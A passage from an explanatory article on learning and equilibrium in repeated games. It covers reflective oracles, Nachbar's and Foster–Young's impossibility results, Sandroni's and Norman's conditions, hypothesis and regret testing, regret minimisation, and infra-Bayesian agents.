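This also shows why tie-breaking matters. Playing T in every tie would still be a best response for player 1, but player 2's forecast would then be wrong by 1/2 in every late round. Since ζ learns to forecast every member of the class, player 1's strategy would have to be outside the class. Players who consult the oracle cannot settle ties by a fixed rule, unlike the earlier players who chose T whenever they were indifferent.

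### Escaping Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar showed that in games like matching pennies, no class can be at once learnable, consistent and diverse in the sense of CS. The oracle class is learnable because ζ dominates it, and consistent because it contains best responses. It also satisfies the translation part of CS, since a program can run any member and swap its H's and T's.

But the class lacks some of the pure companions that CS requires. A pure companion must always choose actions that the original strategy might play. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, in round n, asks the oracle whether the nth machine on the list would play H with a probability above 1/2, and then plays the opposite. If the nth machine is a pure strategy, the two are certain to choose different actions in round n. Every pure strategy in the class is on the list, so each one is certain to differ from this strategy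 in some round and cannot be its companion.

The strategy is also on the list, say at number m. In round m it queries the oracle about itself, which recreates the puzzle of the contrary machine, and it plays H with probability 1/2.

The class contains many pure strategies, including all the computable ones, and Nachbar's evil twin argument applies to them. In matching pennies, no pure strategy in the class comes arbitrarily close to a best response to ζ after every history. But the argument does not extend to every strategy that randomises, because some of the companion strategies it needs are not in the class.

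### Escaping Foster and Young's theorem

Foster and Young's argument relies on random payoff errors that rule out exact indifference, but exact indifference is common under the oracle construction. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle has enough freedom in how it completes non-halting machines to make the values of two actions exactly equal.

Their players can even handle perturbed payoffs, as long as these are computable. In the earlier example, player B was indifferent when A's probability of H was 99/197. If both players have δ = 0 and use ζ, the argument for matching pennies also applies here, and B's forecast equals 99/197 in every round from some point on.

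The construction is consistent with Foster and Young's theorem, which also covers ζ because ζ's forecasts do not depend on the randomly drawn payoffs. If we fix the oracle and ζ, then draw the payoff errors from a narrow continuous distribution, with probability 1 the payoffs are uncomputable and at least one player never learns to predict the other. The convergence theorem covers only computable games, and there are countably many of these, so such a draw produces one with probability 0.

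Wyeth and colleagues also show that any given strategy is computable with some reflective oracle, so a modeller could look for an oracle that encodes the payoffs actually drawn. But then the forecasts would depend on the payoffs, which Foster and Young do not allow. How much the restriction to computable payoffs matters depends on whether payoffs in practice resemble arbitrary real numbers. Sums of money in whole cents are all computable, so the restriction does not exclude any of them.

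### When the players do not know the game

Leike and colleagues published the first version of this solution in 2016. They wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result follows immediately for Bayesian players in a known repeated game if they all know the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, say this was not fully correct. The 2016 paper gave no proof and never explicitly constructed the class of strategies that the result requires. The players also don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

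The later paper also tightens the definition of the oracle so that it may answer at random only at a single threshold. The 2016 definition allowed random answers for every p in the gap that a non-stopping machine leaves. The change makes completed probabilities easier to find and allows more than two actions.

The 2016 work mainly addressed a harder problem, in which players also do not know the game. Their prior covers environments, each combining the rules of a game with the behaviour of all the other players. A reflective oracle gives this class a dominant element too, but a grain of truth is no longer enough for convergence to equilibrium.

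In an example from the 2016 paper, player 1 in matching pennies repeats H, H, T forever, and player 2 always plays H. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds, and player 2 wins one third. Either could win every round by reacting to the other's pattern. But neither knows the rules, and each has a prior that assigns high probability to environments in which they get a payoff of 0 forever if they ever depart from their own routine. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter call such priors dogmatic. Both players give the true environment positive probability, and both correctly predict what will happen if they keep to their routines. Neither learns that departing is safe, because the risk never seems worth taking and so they never try it.

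This would not happen if player 2 knew the payoffs. In matching pennies, a player can expect to win half of all rounds by tossing a coin, whatever the opponent does, so player 2 would not accept winning only a third.

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, avoids the trap by making players explore. The player draws one environment at random from the posterior, acts as though it were the true one until only a small share of the discounted future remains, then updates and draws again. With δ = 0.9 and a share of 1 percent, that takes 44 rounds. This cutoff shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, so the player acts on each draw for longer. Eventually the player draws an environment in which departing from the routine is a good idea, and does so.

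If all players do this with priors over the oracle class, then in every computable game, for every ε above 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The game can be one long interaction without repeated rounds, and the players need not know at first that they have opponents. But the players are no longer maximising expected payoff given their beliefs, so this result does not show that Bayesian players reach equilibrium in unknown games. Their strategies may also be poor after histories that never occur, because no player learns what would have happened there.

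### Sharing an oracle

All of these results require every player to use the same reflective oracle. Many such oracles exist, because there are different ways to assign output probabilities to machines that never halt, and a player with a different oracle may use strategies outside the class that ζ covers. The oracle also supplies part of the equilibrium that learning was supposed to produce. When both players of matching pennies are indifferent, their beliefs and payoffs give them no reason to randomise with equal odds, but the oracle's answers must produce those odds.

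Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle as an assumption about people. More speculatively, they suggest that the assumption may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* makes the assumption more concrete for sequence prediction. It constructs a dominant predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to compute every member of the class. The construction changes the forecast only after the histories T, HT, HHT and so on. It sets each of these forecasts to 1/3 + p/3, where p is one of the probabilities given by one member. No sequence passes through more than one such history, so the change reduces the probability of any sequence by a factor of at most 3, and the predictor remains dominant. Sharing the oracle then amounts to sharing access to this predictor's forecasts.

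*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes an oracle that answers questions about a shared mixture directly instead of about individual machines. This oracle leaves out the probability that a machine never stops, so arbitrary completions no longer affect the forecasts. But all players must have the same prior, whereas a reflective oracle lets them have different ones. Each machine must also limit in advance how many queries it makes before each output, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future. Players can still converge if they plan further ahead and more accurately as the game goes on, but they may not if their planning horizon is fixed, even with a grain of truth.

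Meulemans and colleagues study AI agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, using either kind of oracle. Such agents can treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself may cooperate even in a single round. Kalai and Lehrer's players can't reason this way, because they treat their own choice in a round as independent of the opponent's. Meulemans and colleagues therefore prove convergence to a different kind of equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to beliefs that may link its own actions to those of others.

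### Computing an oracle in the limit

No program can compute a reflective oracle, because another program could then work out the answer for the contrary machine and reliably do the opposite. However, Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate one in the limit. The program builds a table of answers that, at stage k, covers the first k queries, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the machines in these queries for k steps and checks whether their behavior contradicts the table. If no extension of the current table passes the check, the program backtracks and tries a different table.

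There are only finitely many tables at each stage, and because a reflective oracle exists, some branch of the search never fails. Every entry therefore eventually stops changing. But the program can't detect when this has happened, so an entry may still be badly wrong at any given time. ζ and the best responses to it can be approximated in the same way, with the same limitation. They are closer to computable than the original existence proof suggested, but no player could follow them exactly.

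This result also implies that no program can use reflective oracles in general to decide whether other programs stop. A program that could do so could compute the answers of the oracle that the search produces and then contradict them.

### What the class still leaves out

The class is countable, so a pure strategy drawn by tossing a coin for every history has probability zero of belonging to it. The class also excludes the pure strategy that always plays the action to which ζ assigns lower probability, and plays H in a tie. A program with the oracle can approximate this strategy but cannot follow its fixed rule for ties.

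All computable strategies belong to the class whichever reflective oracle we choose. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any others always do.

An opponent outside the class may still be partly predictable. In Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's sequence, for example, every even-numbered term repeats the one before, but Solomonoff's predictor fails to learn this pattern. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* proves that the dominant predictor for the oracle class does learn it. This follows from comparing the dominant predictor with a rival that copies its forecasts for odd-numbered terms and predicts a repeat for even-numbered ones. Programs with the oracle can consult the dominant predictor, so the rival is in the class and the dominant predictor's extra loss against it is bounded. All of that extra loss comes from even-numbered terms, so for it to stay bounded, the dominant predictor's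 forecasts of a repeat must approach certainty.

The paper uses a similar comparison to prove a form of calibration that holds on every sequence, computable or not. The predictor's average error over forecasts in a given range tends to zero, provided that enough forecasts fall in the range and we give gradually less weight to those near its edges. Oakes's impossibility result does not apply, because it relies on putting almost equal forecasts, such as 0.5 and 0.501, in entirely separate groups.

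This limits even a sequence that always does the opposite of the forecast. Whenever the forecast of H is below 0.49, H follows, so every such error is larger than 0.51 and in the same direction. If these forecasts kept occurring, the average error could not tend to zero, so they must eventually stop, and so must forecasts above 0.51. The same argument works for any margin, so the forecasts tend to 1/2. They are wrong by at least 1/2 in every round, but in the long run they are hardly worse than treating each term as a fair coin toss.

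## Can players do well without a prior that covers the opponent's strategy?

Two optimising players who share a reflective oracle can hold beliefs that cover each other's strategies, but no program can compute such an oracle. Players without one can settle for a prior that lets them predict only the opponents they are likely to meet, or they can use a learning method that needs no prior over strategies. Some of these learning methods guarantee a result against every opponent, though a weaker one than a best response would achieve.

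### Learning to forecast only optimal play

Norman proposes a weaker condition than Nachbar's, based on the idea that players need to forecast only optimal play. Each player needs a strategy whose expected payoff stays within ε of the best possible, and the players have to learn to forecast only the play that these strategies produce together. Norman calls this "optimizing learnability" and proves that play then approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, at least as far as the near future is concerned.

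In one coordination game, both players earn 2 if both play H, 1 if both play T, and 0 if they differ. The game meets Nachbar's maxmin requirement, because either action can earn 0, which is less than the minmax payoff of 2/3. But the evil twin of "always H" is "always T", and this pairing earns both players 0.

Norman therefore replaces the pure maxmin with the highest payoff a player can guarantee from a single action when the opponent plays a best reply to it. In the coordination game this payoff is 2, because the best reply to H is H. This is above the minmax, so the conflict need not arise. In matching pennies, where a win earns 1 and a loss −1, the opponent's best reply always wins, so the payoff is still −1. This is below the minmax of 0, and Norman proves that impatient players still face the conflict.

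One of Norman's examples gives both players a uniform prior over strategies with bounded memory. In the simplest case, with one round of memory and δ = 0, each player treats the opponent's chance of playing H after each possible outcome of the previous round as a separate unknown. In round 1 both forecast H with probability 1/2. H is the better action whenever this forecast is above 1/3, so both play it. In every later round t, both players played H in the previous round, and they forecast another H with probability (t − 1)/t. This probability rises from 2/3 in round 3 to 99/100 in round 100, so both players keep choosing H and learn to expect it.

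On this path each player does what "always H" prescribes, and that strategy belongs to the class. "Always H" would be a bad choice against an opponent who kept playing T, because the player would come to expect T and should then switch. Nachbar's consistency condition covers that history because the prior gives it positive probability, even though two optimising players never reach it.

The players must know a bound on each other's memory because, Norman explains, two strategies that have been close so far could otherwise still differ widely later. Patience also complicates the example. If patient players had settled on T and T, earning 1 each, one might want to try H for a while, because the prior leaves open how the opponent would respond.

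Games in which players must randomise remain difficult. Norman shows that the conflict returns for every discount factor if a game meets Nachbar's original requirement and near-optimal play gives every action positive probability after every history.

### Almost absolute continuity

Norman's condition is sufficient for approximate equilibrium. Sandroni (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, looked for a condition that is also necessary, and began with the same coordination game. If each player has a uniform prior over the other's fixed chance of playing H, both follow Laplace's rule and choose H in every round. Each player's prior probability that the other plays H for t rounds is

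1/2 × 2/3 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1),

which tends to zero. Both players therefore give probability 0 to the path that actually occurs. Absolute continuity fails, yet the forecasts become accurate and the play is a Nash equilibrium from the start.

A small change to the belief restores absolute continuity. The player keeps the original forecasts for the first 99 rounds and then, if every move so far has been H, becomes certain that H will continue forever. The original forecasts already give H a probability of at least 100/101 from round 100 on, so the change moves each next-move forecast along this path by less than 0.01. But it raises the probability of endless H from 0 to 1/100.

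Sandroni says that a player's beliefs satisfy almost absolute continuity if, for every ε above 0, they can be changed in a way that meets two conditions. First, the true play must be absolutely continuous with respect to the changed belief. Second, except on a set of paths with true probability below ε, the changed forecasts of the near future must stay within ε of the original ones, and the player's strategy must stay within ε of a best response to the changed belief.

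Sandroni proved that optimising players approach Nash equilibrium if and only if their beliefs meet this condition. The proof assumes that any action a player might take has at least some fixed minimum probability, and Sandroni did not know whether the theorem needs this assumption. Unlike in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the equilibrium is exact, but closeness to it is measured less strictly. Disagreement about the next k rounds gets a weight of 2^(−k), so the distant future hardly matters. Levy's six players can stay away from every exact equilibrium only under the stricter measure, which takes the whole infinite future into account.

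The condition identifies which beliefs succeed, but it gives a player little help in choosing one. We can check it only if we know the players' strategies as well as their beliefs, so it is still an assumption about how well the two fit together. A small change in beliefs can also break that fit. In matching pennies, even the slightest change in a forecast can end a player's indifference, so Sandroni requires only that the strategy be a near-best response to the changed belief.

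### Discarding hypotheses that fail

These conditions describe beliefs that work with Bayes's rule. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003) drops Bayesian updating. Each player in its model holds a single hypothesis about the opponent and replaces it when the evidence goes against it.

1. The player adopts a hypothesis, which is one strategy with a limited memory.
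2. The player uses a near-best response to it that gives every action at least a small probability.
3. At random times, the player starts a test and compares the opponent's moves over the next s rounds with the hypothesis.
4. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new hypothesis at random. Every region of the space of hypotheses has some chance of supplying it.

With suitable settings, the players' strategies form an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game at least 1 − ε of the time. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or strategies, even probabilistically.

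The method works because players take much less time to find an equilibrium than to leave it. Suppose a player hypothesizes that the opponent tosses a fair coin, and rejects this hypothesis if the share of H's in 5,000 rounds differs from one half by 0.05 or more. The chance of rejecting a correct hypothesis is at most 2e^(−25), or about one in 36 billion. Suppose also that only one in 10,000 newly drawn pairs of hypotheses is close enough to an equilibrium to survive testing. The players will probably find such a pair after about 10,000 draws and then keep it for billions of tests. With longer samples the difference is even larger, because the search time grows in proportion to the sample length while the time until a false rejection grows exponentially.

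But the search is slow. If the pauses between tests are as long as the tests, 10,000 draws take about 100 million rounds, or nearly two million years for two firms that set prices every week.

Foster and Young's earlier impossibility theorem assumes perfect optimisation, so it does not apply to these players, who always leave some probability on inferior actions. Limited memory also helps, because responses have the same memory limit as hypotheses, so some hypothesis always describes the opponent's current response. No hypothesis describes how the opponent will revise that response after a failed test, but such revisions are rare with long samples once play is near equilibrium.

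Play never settles permanently, because even a correct hypothesis eventually fails a test by chance. *Learning to Forgive* (Norman, 2006) shows that if two patient players usually replace a failed hypothesis with one close to it, they spend nearly all their time near efficient equilibria that recover from mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players use grim trigger, one accidental defection makes them both keep defecting. They then have little to lose by trying cooperation, so they eventually abandon grim trigger. Perfect tit-for-tat cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. After an accidental defection, two players who use it both defect once and then return to cooperation, so they have much less reason to abandon it.

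In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, Yang and Wu (2025) proved that a related process converges to approximate equilibria in general finite games and can favour those that maximise the worst-off player's payoff on a transformed scale.

A player does not even need to observe the opponent. In *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006), each player keeps one mix of actions for many rounds but occasionally tries an action at random. If some action earned noticeably more in these trials than the usual mix did, the player draws a new mix at random from all possible mixes. In any finite two-player game, with suitable settings, the players' behaviour at any sufficiently late time is an ε-equilibrium of the one-round game with probability at least 1 − ε.

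This guarantee is only probabilistic because no rule can make behaviour converge with certainty to such an equilibrium in every two-player game if players ignore each other's payoffs and respond only to a bounded record of recent play. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved this result.

### Competing with the best fixed action

A player can minimise regret without a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy or a forecast of the opponent's moves. A player's regret after N rounds is the total that the best single action, played in every round, would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus what the player earned. The player aims to make the average regret per round tend to zero, whatever the opponent does.

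A standard method uses exponential weights. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the player sees the opponent's moves. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight, e^(ηG), where G is the total payoff the action would have earned so far and η is a small positive number.

The weights initially add up to |A|, the number of actions. After N rounds their sum is at least e^(ηB), where B is the best action's total. In each round, by an inequality known as Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of the sum rises by at most η times the player's expected payoff plus η²/8. If E is the player's expected total, adding up the rounds gives

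ηB − ln|A| ≤ ηE + Nη²/8.

Dividing by η and choosing η = √(8 ln|A| / N) then gives

B − E ≤ √(N ln|A| / 2).

In matching pennies, one of the two fixed actions wins at least half of all rounds. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, the bound therefore guarantees the following against any opponent, even one who knows the method and sees every past move.

| Rounds | Expected regret, at most | Regret per round, at most | Expected wins, at least |
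|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 | 0.059 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 0.0059 | 4,941 |
| 1,000,000 | 589 | 0.00059 | 499,411 |

According to *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a player who sees only their own payoffs can still keep regret to the order of √(|A|N).

These guarantees do not contradict the proof that every forecasting rule fails against some opponent. Kosoy calls their goal "relatively 'modest'". The player is measured against the best fixed action, and that action does worse too when the opponent is hard to predict. The player must also randomise so that the opponent cannot know which action is coming.

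The benchmark is modest, as an opponent who alternates between H and T shows. Over 10,000 rounds the best fixed action wins 5,000, so a player who wins 4,941 has met the standard, even though someone who noticed the pattern could have won nearly every round. We can raise the benchmark by adding two rules to the list of actions: repeat the opponent's last move, and play the opposite of it. With four options, the bound on regret rises from 59 to 83. Playing the opposite wins at least 9,999 rounds against the alternating opponent, so the player now expects at least 9,916 wins. But no list of this kind contains a good reply to every opponent, so the difficulty of covering all strategies also applies to choosing a benchmark.

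Regret also ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against any given move, so the regret for not always defecting equals the number of rounds in which the player cooperated. Payoffs in this game run from 0 to 4, which multiplies the bound by four, so the player cooperates in at most 236 of 10,000 rounds on average. Against the grim trigger, the player then earns about 1 per round, when constant cooperation would have earned 3. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) notes that regret learners necessarily converge to defection in this game.

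The bound is also of little use to an impatient player. With δ = 0.9, the first 20 rounds carry 88 percent of the total weight, and over those rounds the bound allows a regret of 2.6.

If all players keep their average regret close to zero, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria of the one-round game. These are distributions over joint actions from which no player would gain by switching to a single fixed action. Regret matching, a method by Hart and Mas-Colell, uses a stricter test. For each action, it checks whether another would have done better in the rounds when the player used it. As Foster and Young explain, the frequencies then approach the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by disobeying a mediator who privately recommends an action to each.

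Neither result implies that players approach a Nash equilibrium in any round. For example, two players in the coordination game could both choose H in odd rounds and T in even rounds. The resulting frequencies are a correlated equilibrium, but no Nash equilibrium of the one-round game produces them.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the opponent open

A prior can also fail because every strategy in it specifies the opponent's behaviour completely. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and others developed in research on AI alignment, allows hypotheses that specify only part of that behaviour. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The player assigns no probabilities to the members of the set and chooses the strategy with the best worst-case expected payoff.

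In matching pennies, for example, a player might hypothesise that the opponent plays H in every even-numbered round. This hypothesis covers uncountably many strategies, because the odd-numbered moves can form any sequence and may depend on the player's past moves. The player can win every even round by playing H and half of the odd rounds on average by tossing a coin. This guarantees an average of 0.75 against every opponent the hypothesis allows. A Bayesian who regards the odd moves as fair coin tosses has no reason to randomise and might lose all the odd rounds.

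In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could hypothesise only that the opponent cooperates as long as the player does, and leave open what follows a defection. This hypothesis covers the grim trigger, tit-for-tat and uncountably many other strategies. With δ = 0.9, constant cooperation guarantees a total of 30. Defecting at the start guarantees at most 13, because the player can get no more than that against a grim trigger. A player following the worst-case rule therefore cooperates, whereas regret minimisation leads to defection.

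A player may also put ordinary prior weights on several such hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how updating then works. Bayes's rule discards the outcomes that an observation rules out. The infra-Bayesian rule records the payoff each distribution would have produced in those cases, because that payoff affects which distribution was worst when the player made the plan. This keeps later choices consistent with the original plan. The paper presents the first working agent of this kind, for problems without changing states. In experiments, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with this sort of uncertainty, but this is not a theorem about repeated games.

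### What follows for games

The strongest theorems concern games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) compares the player's total with the worst-case value of a true hypothesis. A hypothesis is true if the opponent's behaviour never violates it. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a player with low regret against all of them does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. For instance, if an opponent alternates between T and H, starting with T, then "H in even rounds" and "alternates from T" are both true, and the second guarantees that the player can win every round.

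The forecasting method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's forecasts lie outside the set that the hypothesis allows. The forecasts always keep the bettors' total wealth constant. A true hypothesis's bettor who kept profiting would eventually have more than the total, so the forecasts cannot stay far outside the true set. With 1,000 hypotheses, the squared Hellinger distances between the forecasts and the true set add up to at most ln(200,000), about 12.2, with probability 99 percent, however many rounds there are. Each distance is between 0 and 1. Like the log-loss bound for a Bayesian prior, this limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

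The paper applies this approach to two-player zero-sum games with changing states, played in T separate episodes. With H steps per episode, S states and A actions, the regret bound is of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors and with suitably scaled payoffs. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Increasing T a hundredfold raises the new bound by a factor of about 10 and the old one by a factor of about 22. However, the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can match its dependence on T.

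Partial hypotheses can also be hard to learn. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner who may predict several possible outcomes at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual outcome and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. For every class of hypotheses, the best possible bound on mistakes in N rounds is constant, of order √N, or of order N, up to logarithmic factors. If the bound is of order N, the class is not learnable in any useful sense.

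A player still needs at least one true hypothesis, a requirement that is a weaker form of the grain of truth. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees only what the player could secure without learning about the opponent. In matching pennies that means winning half of all rounds, and in the prisoner's dilemma it means a payoff of 1 per round. To do better, the player needs hypotheses that identify useful regularities. Episodes also matter, because a player who defects once to test a grim trigger can never restore cooperation in a single endless game but can start again in a new episode.

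Much less is settled for games in which both players can gain. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a research proposal, argues but does not prove that infra-Bayesian agents in two-player repeated games typically reach outcomes where neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

One proof covers large populations, where each player meets randomly drawn opponents from the other populations in every round and plays a one-round game. Each player then survives with probability γ, and a newcomer with an empty history replaces anyone who dies. A fixed-point argument shows that, whatever rules the players use, some distribution of histories stays the same from round to round. If γ is 0.99, players in this steady state have seen 99 rounds on average, and about 10 percent have seen fewer than ten.

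In a steady state, a player faces opponents whose moves are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Anyone who learns to respond well to such draws plays almost optimally after enough rounds, so as γ approaches 1, the average behaviour in steady states approaches Nash equilibria of the one-round game. This argument applies to infra-Bayesian players, Bayesians whose prior includes every such distribution, and players who simply expect past frequencies to continue. The problem of covering the opponent's strategy doesn't arise, because no player's moves noticeably affect later opponents. The argument therefore doesn't show that partial hypotheses help when the same two players keep meeting. It also doesn't establish whether populations that start outside a steady state ever reach one.
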